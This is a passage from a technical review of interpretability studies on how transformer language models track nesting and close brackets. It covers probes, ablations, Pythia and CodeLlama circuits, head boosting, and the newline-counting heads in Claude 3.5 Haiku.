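Sharma and colleagues also fitted probes to the residual stream at the end of the network. A probe for the type of the innermost open bracket was right every time, even on strings much longer or deeper than those used to fit it. A probe for depth was less accurate. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the basic model, which fell to 0.18 on longer strings and 0.38 on deeper ones. A third probe estimated the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance, and its errors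 were larger than those from always predicting the average distance. The researchers call all three quantities decodable, but this seems overstated for distance.

Blocking attention to the innermost open bracket reduced long-distance accuracy on the harder languages by 0.967, to about 0.03, which is roughly what the models would get by guessing among 20 to 40 types. Blocking a random link reduced accuracy by 0.014. This control is rather weak, since nearly all other links carry almost no attention. But the main result doesn't depend on it, because the drop to near chance shows that the models have no other way to get the bracket type they need.

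Activation patching located the step more precisely. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored activations from the original run at the prediction position. Restoring the residual stream before the second layer's attention had no effect, but restoring it afterwards repaired the prediction every time. They acknowledge that the later patch had to work, because everything after that point depends only on the restored activation. The earlier patch's failure is more informative because it shows that the bracket type reaches this position through the second head and not before.

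The specialized head can appear in different layers. One further model, trained from a different random starting point, reached comparable accuracy with this head in the first layer. Anyone looking for the same head in another model may therefore have to search the whole network.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple English sentences, where the model had to match a verb to its subject across up to three intervening nouns. Blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth model partly used the first layer, and failed when they blocked the link in both layers.

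### Whether the models use depth

Removing the depth directions from the residual stream had no effect on long-distance accuracy in the harder languages. Removing a few of the distance directions also had little effect. Accuracy fell by 0.015 without the eight dimensions that the distance probe relied on most, compared with 0.485 without eight random dimensions. Removing 16 of the probe's dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.316, still less than removing 16 random ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a quantity can be decodable without the model using it.

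This is right in general, but it doesn't follow that these models don't use depth, and some of the paper's results suggest they do.

The probes read the residual stream after the last layer, and the researchers appear to have removed the directions there too. By then the second head has already attended to the innermost open bracket and copied its type. In the construction by Yao and colleagues, depth is used mostly before that point, in the head's queries and keys. A model that followed the construction exactly would give the same main results: depth would be readable at the end, removing it there would not change which closing bracket the model chooses, and blocking the attention link would ruin the choice. But the head would still need depth to find the right bracket.

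An appendix to the paper by Sharma and colleagues tests this earlier stage. They mapped the probes' directions into the second head's queries and keys and removed them before the head computed its attention. Attention on the innermost open bracket fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.890 when they removed 32. They accept that these directions help determine where the head attends. But they report no comparison with removing random dimensions, which had done so much damage in the residual stream, and they don't separate the depth directions from the distance directions.

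In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that depth guides the head. They trained similar two-layer models on Dyck-(20, 10). In the first layer, the head attended broadly, with extra weight on the first token, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets pointed in opposite directions. In the second layer, the direction of the key and query vectors varied with depth, and later positions had longer vectors. This is close to the scoring rule that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand, which has one term for depth and another for recency. The evidence is descriptive and doesn't come from an intervention, but together with the appendix it makes a good case that depth helps steer the head.

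Removing a probe's directions may also fail to remove the information. Sharma and colleagues tried the same operation on the type of the innermost open bracket, and it had a much smaller effect than blocking the link. They take this to mean that the model uses the innermost bracket in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. However, the head can only influence the prediction by writing to the residual stream, so the bracket type must be there in a form that the model uses. If the method missed that information, its failure to find an effect for depth is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use depth.

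The result is also limited because long-distance accuracy covers only positions where a bracket closes. Once the head has found the innermost open bracket, the model doesn't need depth to choose the type of the closing bracket. It would need depth at the end of the network to avoid opening an eleventh nested bracket in Dyck-(20, 10). Removing the depth directions might well damage that prediction, but long-distance accuracy would not measure the damage.

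The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than "decodable but not used". These models probably need depth to choose a closing bracket until the second head has run, but they do not seem to need it afterwards.

### Other attention patterns that solve the task

A head that attends to the innermost open bracket is easy to interpret, but a model doesn't need one. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can generate a Dyck language even if its heads attend equally to all tokens.

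The first layer could label every bracket with its type and depth, and the second head could then add up the values of all the brackets. If each closing bracket's value is the exact opposite of its opening bracket's value, every finished pair cancels out. After token 6 of the example string, only the `(` at depth 1 and the `{` at depth 2 remain in the sum, and the MLP has to pick the deeper one. The attention pattern would be flat, even though the head's output contains all the information needed to choose `}`.

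Many uneven patterns work just as well. For example, a head could attend twice as strongly to closing brackets if their values were half as large. The general requirement is that finished bracket pairs cancel, which Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. They proved that models of this kind must satisfy it to predict correctly at every length. If finished pairs did not cancel, enough of them could outweigh the one bracket that determines the answer.

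Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. All models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not single out the innermost open bracket. The patterns also differed greatly between models trained from different random starting points. The researchers measured the difference between two patterns as the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights. Over 40 starting points, it averaged 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with the 2.85 expected for completely random patterns.

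This seems to contradict the very regular heads that Sharma and colleagues found, but their task was much larger. Wen and colleagues used two bracket types and four depths, which make 8 kinds of open bracket to keep apart in a sum, and these fit easily into their models' 50 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues used 20 types and 10 depths, which make 200 kinds, and their models had at most 64 dimensions. Copying the type of a single bracket needs far fewer dimensions. The longer strings may also have favored a focused head, since each bracket contributes less to an average over hundreds of tokens. No one seems to have varied the number of types and the string length separately to see which matters.

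Some of the variety in attention patterns came from the first layer. When Wen and colleagues replaced that layer with fixed labels for bracket type and depth, the average difference between patterns dropped from about 2.2 to 0.24 for one encoding of the labels. With other encodings, the patterns looked different again. A head's attention pattern thus depends partly on how earlier layers encode the text, even when the task and the information are the same.

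Not all of the flexible solutions worked well on long strings. The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens than on short ones, and those that violated the balance condition most tended to do worst. Results improved when an extra training objective penalized any change in the predictions caused by putting a group of finished pairs before the string.

### Predicting what a model does with new strings

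Friedman and colleagues asked whether a description that fits a head on familiar strings still fits on unfamiliar ones. Their models' second head attended mostly to the innermost open bracket. They simplified this head by reducing its keys and queries to a few dimensions, by sorting them into a small number of clusters, or by putting all the attention weight on the highest-scoring position. They then compared each simplified model with the original.

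A version of the model reduced to four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training and only the bracket types were changed. On new patterns, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the reduced version often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75 percent right. A version with eight dimensions made many errors at depths 11 and 12, where the original mostly succeeded.

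Putting all the attention weight on one position caused the opposite error. That version matched the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. On those strings, the original often gave the most weight to the correct bracket, but gave enough to other positions to make the prediction wrong. Saying that the head "attends to the innermost open bracket" would describe it fairly at familiar depths but overestimate the model at greater ones.

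Friedman and colleagues repeated the dimension test on models with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict Java code one character at a time. The simplified heads were again less faithful on other programming languages, especially for closing brackets and repeated words, but not on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in the training data. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also indicates the bracket type, so the model relies less on any one head. The same could be true of other documents with many cues to their structure.

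Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a head's attention on familiar strings can predict how the model will treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket. Every string in the training data was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get the same score by checking the nesting or by merely comparing the two totals.

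Strings such as `())(` distinguish counting brackets from checking their order. The totals match, but the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, and a negative depth means that a closing bracket came before its opening bracket. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in training. On a thousand strings like `())(`, 66 models accepted every one, as they would if they only counted brackets, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. The rest fell in between.

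Li and colleagues then looked for heads that separate positions of negative depth from all others. They examined attention at the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. A head qualified if it separated the positions correctly on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds. Models that had at least one such head when tested on familiar strings were much more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings, even when compared with models that had the same number of layers and training settings. Single-layer models had no such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

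To test whether the models relied on these patterns, the researchers made every head attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that had always attended more to positions of negative depth then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings. Models with heads that had attended to positions matching the sign of the final depth tended to reject more of them. Across the population of models, this second attention pattern was correlated with following the nesting rule, but within an individual model it apparently interfered with doing so. Making one head at a time attend evenly had the same effects, but weaker.

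Two problems weaken the second finding. First, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior on the new strings, but when they sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings instead, flattening the attention tended to reduce accuracy for both types. This may be because a quarter of the heads that matched the sign of the final depth on familiar strings switched to favoring negative depths on new ones. Second, the test set contains only strings that a model should reject, so any change that makes a model more likely to reject unusual strings would count as an improvement.

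The flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. Such backups could also have hidden a need for the depth directions in the harder languages, which Sharma and colleagues tested only on strings like those in training.

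## Closing brackets in pretrained language models

A transformer trained only on brackets can use a whole attention head to match them, but models trained on ordinary text and code need their heads for many other tasks. In the models researchers have examined, many components affect the prediction of a closing bracket, and some make the wrong token more likely. The evidence comes from two research groups, which both used artificial prompts and models released in 2023 or earlier, so the error rates they reported don't describe current systems.

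### Five stages in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) traced how Pythia-1B closes brackets, mainly to have a known circuit to compare with the shape of the model's loss around its trained weights. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

Their prompts consist of the word "Brackets:" and a Dyck string with two or four types of bracket. They used two measures to score the model wherever the next token is a closing bracket. Accuracy is the share of these positions where the right closing bracket is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The contrast is the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of a wrong one picked at random.

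With four bracket types, the accuracy was 59.5 percent, but this understates the model's ability. Its top choice was an opening bracket at 31 percent of the positions, and opening another bracket was legal at most of the scored positions. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the right one ranked first 86 percent of the time.

To find the circuit, they set each component's output to zero in turn and measured the contrast. They also started from an ablated model and restored components step by step until 80 percent of the contrast had returned. This gave them a list of candidate components. They worked out the candidates' roles from attention patterns, probes, direct effects on the logits, and path patching. Path patching replaces a component's output only where one particular later component reads it, which shows whether that later component depends on it.

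The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages. L14H1 stands for head 1 in layer 14, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Stage | Attention heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the token | all eight heads in layer 0 | layer 0 |
| Update the stack | L1H1, L2H1, L2H5 | layers 1 to 5 |
| Read the required type | L7H2, L7H4, L7H5, L9H4, L14H1 | none |
| Map the type to a closing bracket | none | layer 11 |
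| Shape the final prediction | none | layers 13 to 15 |

In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the token's embedding. It acts as a lookup table that gives the same output for every `[`. The second-stage components then write a record of the open brackets to the residual stream. Heads in layers 7 to 14 bring the type of the innermost open bracket to the current position, and the MLP in layer 11 raises the score of the matching closing bracket.

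The set of heads in the circuit is less clearly defined than the table suggests. An appendix to the paper lists eleven heads that read the required type, including four of the five in the main text but not the fifth, L7H5.

The role of the first-layer heads is also doubtful. Setting all eight to zero halved the contrast, from 3.56 to 1.78, but replacing each head's output with its average at the same position over many strings reduced it by only 0.14. On these strings, the heads' contribution therefore depends mostly on position and very little on the actual brackets. In natural text with brackets, the same replacement reduced the contrast by 1.69 out of 13.16, so the heads' response to the particular text matters more there.

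### Removing the record of open brackets

Ji and colleagues described the record that the second stage writes as a stack with numbered slots, in which slot 1 holds the outermost open bracket. They fitted the part of the residual stream that depends on the stack with a sum:

$$\hat h = b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(o_i+e_{i,\,t(i)}\big)$$

Here *d* is the depth, *b* is a constant vector, *o*ᵢ marks slot *i* as occupied, and *e* encodes the type *t*(*i*) of the bracket in that slot. After `( [`, for example, the sum contains *o*₁ and the vector for a round bracket in slot 1, plus *o*₂ and the vector for a square bracket in slot 2. Each slot uses four directions, one for being occupied and three for the bracket type, because its four type vectors sum to zero. Six slots therefore span 24 directions.

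The researchers then removed these 24 directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. The contrast also fell, to 37 percent of its normal value. A shift toward opening brackets would have lowered the accuracy but not the contrast, so the model had become worse at distinguishing between closing brackets.

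This is stronger evidence than a successful probe. It also avoids a problem with the tests on tiny bracket models, where researchers removed information about nesting depth at the end of the network, after the model had probably finished using it. Ji and colleagues intervened in layers 1 to 5, before the heads that look up the required bracket type.

However, the 24 directions hold both the depth and the types, so the test can't show which of the two the model depends on. It also reveals little about individual heads, because the published breakdown of this group covers only MLPs. Removing the stack directions from the layer 3 MLP alone caused a drop of 18.7 percentage points, much of the total, whereas removing them from the layer 2 MLP caused no drop. The heads L1H1, L2H1 and L2H5 may contribute much less to the stack than the MLPs around them.

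The model's record of the stack is far from perfect. Classifiers trained to read the type in each slot from the residual stream at layer 5 were right 79 percent of the time for the outermost slot and 50 percent for the fourth, where guessing would give about 25 percent. Removing the stack directions from the MLPs lowered these figures by 20 to 34 points, while removing random directions lowered them by at most about 2 points.

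A later component must still pick out the innermost bracket from a sum over all the open ones. In strings made only of opening brackets, ten directions were enough to capture 95 percent of the code for all fifteen slots, so the slots overlap heavily. But the type vectors for slot 15 were about six times as long as those for slot 1, so the most deeply nested bracket contributes most to the sum. A component that reads the strongest type signal would therefore often get the innermost bracket. This mechanism is inferred from the fitted vectors, and an intervention would have to confirm it. Some tiny transformers can use a similar solution, in which a head sums over all open brackets and an MLP picks the deepest.

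Ji and colleagues also tried the removal on natural text, at 177 positions with a closing bracket. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 58.2 percent, compared with a drop from 60.1 to 20.9 percent on artificial strings of the same length. The effect may be smaller because natural text contains other cues to the right bracket, or because directions fitted to artificial strings capture only part of the model's record in natural text. With so few positions and no random directions for comparison, the result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

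### The heads that read the required type

L14H1 seems to be the most important head for choosing the closing bracket. Three directions in the residual stream distinguish the four closing brackets. Removing these directions from the output of L14H1 alone lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, about as much as removing them from the MLP in layer 11. Removing them from all 15 components that directly affect the choice (eleven heads and four MLPs) lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 39.3 percent.

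For each of the last three MLPs, the same removal *raised* accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The removed part of their output lowers the model's score for the correct closing bracket. These MLPs may help on ordinary text, perhaps by keeping the model from being too confident, but the experiments don't test this.

L14H1 is much less precise than the specialized heads in tiny bracket models, which put over 98 percent of their attention on the innermost open bracket. In a test with distances of up to 24 tokens, L14H1 gave its highest weight to the matching opening bracket in only 17.6 percent of cases. In a related test, it put an average of 18 percent of its attention there. That average is well above what an even spread over dozens of tokens would give, but L14H1 would be hard to recognize as a bracket-matching head from a few of its attention patterns.

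Ji and colleagues examined how the head finds the matching bracket when it succeeds. Pythia encodes position by rotating part of each query and key through an angle that grows with the position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. In L14H1, 64 of the 256 entries in each query and key rotate. With only the other 192, the head still gave its highest weight to the matching bracket in 15.3 percent of cases. With only the rotating entries, it did so in 0.04 percent, so this head can almost never find the bracket from distance alone.

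They then replaced the matching bracket's key with the key of a different type of opening bracket at the same position in another string. Attention to the matching bracket fell by about two thirds, from 0.183 to 0.063, so the key must encode something about the bracket besides its position. That could be its type, but a bracket in another string will often differ in depth too. A head that attends to brackets at the right depth, as in the hand-written construction for Dyck languages, might produce the same drop. Swapping in keys that match in depth but not in type would separate these possibilities.

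The other reading heads are harder to characterize because their importance changes during training. The table shows how much the contrast dropped on strings with two bracket types when the researchers set one head to zero. A negative value means that the model did better without that head.

| Head set to zero | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
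| L7H2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| L7H4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| L7H5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

In the final model, only L7H2 helps by this measure. Any argument for including L7H4 and L7H5 in the circuit must rely on the other evidence, such as attention patterns and path patching.

Ablating heads one at a time can also underestimate their importance. At step 32,000, setting each of the eight first-layer heads to zero separately produced drops that added up to only 0.078, while setting all eight to zero together produced a drop of 2.80. The remaining heads could apparently compensate for the loss of any one. By the end of training, the single drops added up to 1.33 and the joint drop was 1.56, so most of this redundancy had gone and single ablations would have revealed that the heads mattered.

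### Depth is readable before training

Ji and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the residual stream at layer 2 in all 154 saved versions of the model, from random starting weights to the final one. They measured each probe by its R² on new strings, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. On strings with two bracket types, the probe for depth had an R² of 0.864 before any training. The probe for the distance to the innermost open bracket started at 0.034, reached 0.558 by step 2,000, and ended at 0.684.

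The likely reason is that an untrained head already computes a running average, though this is an inference from how attention works, not a result of the experiment. Random starting weights are usually small, so all query-key products are close to zero and the head spreads its attention almost evenly. The embeddings of opening and closing brackets are random but different, so a probe can read depth divided by position from the average, as in the hand-written construction. The probe could estimate the position from the words before the string, whose share of the average shrinks as the string grows.

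An average cannot supply the distance to the innermost open bracket, because that depends on the order of the brackets:

| String so far | Opening | Closing | Depth | Innermost open bracket | Distance from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( ( ) ( )` | 3 | 2 | 1 | position 1 | 4 |
| `( ) ( ( )` | 3 | 2 | 1 | position 3 | 2 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the same output for both strings, and both end in the same token. To tell them apart, the model has to identify which brackets are already matched, which it must learn to do in training.

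The difference was smaller on strings with four bracket types. There, the distance probe's R² was already 0.226 before training, rose to 0.637 by step 2,000 and then fell to 0.589. Some information about distance is evidently available from random features too, perhaps because distances tend to be short in shallow strings.

A probe can show that a trained model has learned to track nesting only if the probe predicts depth clearly better than one fitted to the same model with random weights.

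### Closing parentheses in seven older models

The second group, at George Mason University, worked with lines of Python instead of bare bracket strings. Rai and colleagues tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt is a comment such as `#print the string 454`, followed on the next line by unfinished code that needs one to four closing parentheses:

- `print(454`
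- `print(str(454`
- `print(str(str(454`
- `print(str(str(str(454`

The tokenizers of all seven models have a single token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four, so each model has to get the count right in one step. All the models were nearly perfect with one and two parentheses but differed widely on three and four, as the first columns of the next table show.

The researchers then used the logit lens to score every head on each of the four tasks. A head passed a task if it favored the right token on at least 70 percent of the prompts. The last four columns give the number of heads that passed exactly one, two, three or all four tasks.

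| Model | Accuracy, three | Accuracy, four | Heads in the model | Passed one | Passed two | Passed three | Passed four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
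| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 5,520 heads in the seven models, only 24 passed more than one task, and only two passed more than two. Passing a single task is weak evidence that a head tracks anything, because a head that favors the double parenthesis on every prompt will score 100 percent on the two-parenthesis task.

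The prompts are also a limited test of depth. They contain no closing parentheses, so the number of open calls equals the number of calls so far. A head that counts occurrences of `str` would be enough, much as the counting head in OpenAI's sparse model could do its task without subtracting closed brackets.

Single MLP neurons did worse than heads, and none passed more than two tasks. Rai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream and can change only its size and sign. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama had an average activation of −1.04 on prompts that needed one parenthesis, which raised the score of the single parenthesis. On prompts that needed four, the average was 1.29, which raised the scores of the triple and quadruple parentheses together. The neuron can therefore separate few parentheses from many, but not three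 from four. An attention head is more flexible because its output depends on the tokens it attends to.

### Head L30H0 in CodeLlama

Only one head, L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b, passed all four tasks. CodeLlama-7b is a version of Llama 2 trained further on code. The head was right on almost 100 percent of the prompts, while the full model averaged 96 percent. According to Rai and colleagues, it attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open.

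Three members of the same group had singled out this head a few months earlier in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025). They tested CodeLlama-7b on 168 prompts with between 2 and 12 opening parentheses. Some prompts also contain closing parentheses. For instance, `print(str(str(str(str(1))` has five opening parentheses and two closing ones, so three more are needed. These prompts test nesting better because the model can't find the answer by counting only the opening parentheses.

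The model got 88 percent of the prompts right. All 20 errors came from prompts that needed three more closing parentheses and had 9 to 11 opening ones. The model got all the prompts that needed four right, and none of those had more than eight opening parentheses. The total number of parentheses therefore seems to have mattered more than how many were missing.

Miller and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer. The correct token typically became the top candidate at layer 25 of 32 when two parentheses were missing, but only in the final layers when three or four were missing. Attention contributed at least as much as the MLPs to favoring the correct token over the token with one fewer parenthesis. A few heads accounted for most of attention's contribution.

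L30H0 and L27H24 have very similar attention patterns, and both attend to a token that is useful for working out the nesting depth. L30H0 favored the right token in all three groups of prompts, but L27H24 always promoted the double parenthesis. L27H24 was one of the two most helpful heads when two parentheses were missing, but it pushed the model toward an error when three or four were missing.

The two papers describe the attention of L30H0 slightly differently. Miller and colleagues say that it attends to the *innermost* unclosed function call, while the other paper describes its target as the first function name with an open parenthesis. In `print(str(str(454`, the innermost call is the second `str`, but the first is `print`. The difference may be only one of wording, since the innermost call is also the first unclosed one when reading backward from the end of the line.

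The distinction affects how the head could work. A token's residual stream contains information only about the text up to that point. At `print`, it can't include the number of calls that follow, so a head that attended only to `print` would have to get the count from somewhere else, such as the strength of its attention. At the second `str`, earlier layers could already have computed that this is the third call, which matches the three parentheses the line needs. If some calls are already closed, the depth of the innermost open call still equals the number of parentheses missing. Miller and colleagues' description therefore allows a simpler mechanism, in which L30H0 finds the innermost open call and copies its depth.

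This would also mean that L30H0 doesn't compute nesting depth on its own. Some earlier component would have to determine the depth of each call and write it to the residual stream at the function name. Neither team looked for such a component, and neither seems to have blocked L30H0's attention to see whether the model's answer changes.

### How weaker components outweigh a reliable head

CodeLlama makes mistakes even though one of its heads is nearly always right. Rai and colleagues found that this happens because the final logits are roughly the sum of what all the heads and MLPs contribute, and most of these contributions are imprecise.

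The researchers counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half the highest score it gave any token. Some components nearly always promoted the right token, but all of these also raised the scores of wrong tokens. The model is usually correct because the right token gets a slightly higher total score across components.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose that one reliable head adds 2.0 to the lead of the right token over its nearest rival, and that thirty other components each take away 0.1. The right token ends up with

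$$2.0-30\times 0.1=-1.0,$$

so it loses, even though no single component has anything like the influence of the reliable head. If we multiply the output of the reliable head by 1.6, the result is 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2, and the right token wins.

RASTEER, the method Rai and colleagues propose, does this with a small group of heads. It ranks heads by the number of tasks they pass and breaks ties by F1 score, which combines how often a head promotes the right token with how rarely it promotes a wrong one. It then multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which the researchers chose for each model using separate prompts. The heads and the factor stay the same at every token position, however many parentheses the prompt needs.

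Five boosted heads took GPT-2 XL from 0 to 100 percent on the three-parenthesis task. With ten boosted heads, accuracy on the four-parenthesis task rose to about 100 percent in five of the seven models:

| Model | Before | With ten heads boosted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87% | about 100% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 83% | about 100% |

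GPT-2 Medium also reached this level with enough heads. GPT-2 Small did not, even with sixty heads, and the researchers could not explain why. Boosting neurons instead of heads helped little or not at all, especially in the smaller models.

Accuracy on lines that require one or two closing parentheses stayed almost perfect throughout, so the boost does not just make the model prefer longer runs of parentheses. The chosen heads must carry some information about how many parentheses a line requires, and the unmodified models must have given that information too little weight.

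The boost did little harm to performance on other coding tasks. With twenty boosted heads, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, fell from 30.5 to 29.9 percent, and Pythia's rose from 10.4 to 11.0 percent, a change of one problem each. Llama2-7b's score rose from 11.6 to 17.1 percent, a gain of nine problems.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. The test prompts use the same four templates as the prompts for ranking the heads, with only the three-digit number changed. Near-perfect scores on them therefore don't show that the boosted models would close parentheses correctly in longer or more varied programs.

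The experiments also show that individual heads can be replaceable, and that no single head in Pythia-6.9b is the one that counts parentheses. The researchers selected one group of four heads with RASTEER and another with activation patching. The groups had no heads in common, but boosting either one was enough to reach about 100 percent accuracy on the four-parenthesis task.

Boosting works only for heads that affect the output directly. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues reached about 100 percent accuracy by boosting ten well-chosen heads. When they also boosted five heads that activation patching had identified as important but that act at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4 percent. Those heads presumably pass information to later components that work only when it stays within its usual range. RASTEER ranks heads using the logit lens, so it leaves such heads out.

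Miller and colleagues suggest that a model might use the same components for other kinds of nesting, such as indentation in Python or curly braces in JavaScript, but they left the question to future work. Indentation would be the closest to markdown lists, where the number of spaces at the start of a line also depends on how many levels are open. Nobody seems to have checked whether L30H0 responds to indentation.

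## Measuring distance from the last line break

Indentation is the distance, in characters, between the last newline and the first word on a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, traces how the model measures distance from a newline when it breaks lines in fixed-width plain text. The study covers line endings rather than indentation. Several early heads each contribute a rough estimate of the count, and no single head holds all of it. Later heads compare the total with the width of the line.

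### What the model needs to know to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes nine characters with its space and would bring the line to 51, so the model should output a newline. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, so the model should continue on the same line.

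To decide whether to break the line, the model needs the number of characters since the last newline, the line width, and the length of the word it is about to write. None of these is in the token sequence it receives.

The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 42, so the limit must be between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40, which leaves 40 or 41. The researchers did not establish whether Haiku infers the width this precisely, or how it combines earlier lines. But by the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

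### How one head can count from a newline

The counting heads in Haiku's first layer use the previous newline as an attention sink. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight these heads give to new tokens reduces the weight on that newline.

An appendix to the study describes a simplified head of this kind. Just after a line break, the head puts all its attention on the newline. Each later token receives a weight of α, so after *j* tokens the newline keeps 1 − α*j*. The newline adds nothing to the head's output. Every other token adds α times a vector that points in a fixed direction and whose length is the token's character count. The length of the output is therefore α times the number of characters on the line.

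Here is this head on the line about aluminum, with α = 0.05 and each word counted as one token together with its space and punctuation:

| Latest token | Tokens since the newline | Weight left on the newline | Characters so far | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 1 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.35 |
| with | 2 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.60 |
| atomic | 3 | 0.85 | 19 | 0.95 |
| number | 4 | 0.80 | 26 | 1.30 |
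| 13, | 5 | 0.75 | 30 | 1.50 |
| also | 6 | 0.70 | 35 | 1.75 |
| called | 7 | 0.65 | 42 | 2.10 |

Dividing 2.10 by 0.05 gives 42, the correct count. The head can do this only because Haiku's token embeddings contain the lengths of the tokens.

The averaging head in OpenAI's sparse transformer went wrong when other text diluted its average. This head avoids the problem because it does not attend to anything before the newline, so the count restarts on each line.

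In the simplified head, the newline has no weight left after 1/α tokens, here 20. A real softmax also makes it hard to keep α constant. If the newline's score stays ln 20 above that of every other token on the line, the newline gets 20/(20 + *j*) of the attention after *j* tokens. That share is 0.74 after seven tokens and still 0.5 after twenty, so each new token adds less to the output than the one before.

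### Several heads with different offsets

Haiku gets around these limits by using several heads, each of which starts to shift attention away from the newline at a different point in the line. Gurnee and colleagues report that one of them, L0H1, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight.

When L0H1 attends to the newline, it promotes counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable because the line has only just begun. When it doesn't attend to the newline at all, it defaults to a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. It also lowers the estimate when the tokens it attends to are short and raises it when they are long. When L0H1 divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, it outputs a mixture of the two estimates.

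Two hypothetical heads show why different offsets help. Head A starts to shift its attention four tokens after the last line break and finishes at eight. Head B starts at eight and finishes at sixteen.

| Tokens since the newline | Head A's weight on the newline | Head B's weight on the newline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

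Head A's attention to the newline is the same after 8 tokens as after 16, and head B's is the same after 4 as after 8, but the two values together distinguish all five rows.

The summed output of five heads in Haiku's first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93. With eleven heads from the first two layers, this rose to 0.97. The second-layer heads also refine the first layer's estimate. Attention outputs affected the count about four times as much as MLPs did, and the researchers left MLPs out of their account.

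These figures describe what the heads write to the residual stream. They don't show how well Haiku would break lines without L0H1, because the study ablated directions in the residual stream rather than individual heads.

### Why the count lies on a curve

The simplest way to store a count is as the length of a vector in a fixed direction, as in the simplified head, but the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one, and layer normalization would erase much of the difference. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

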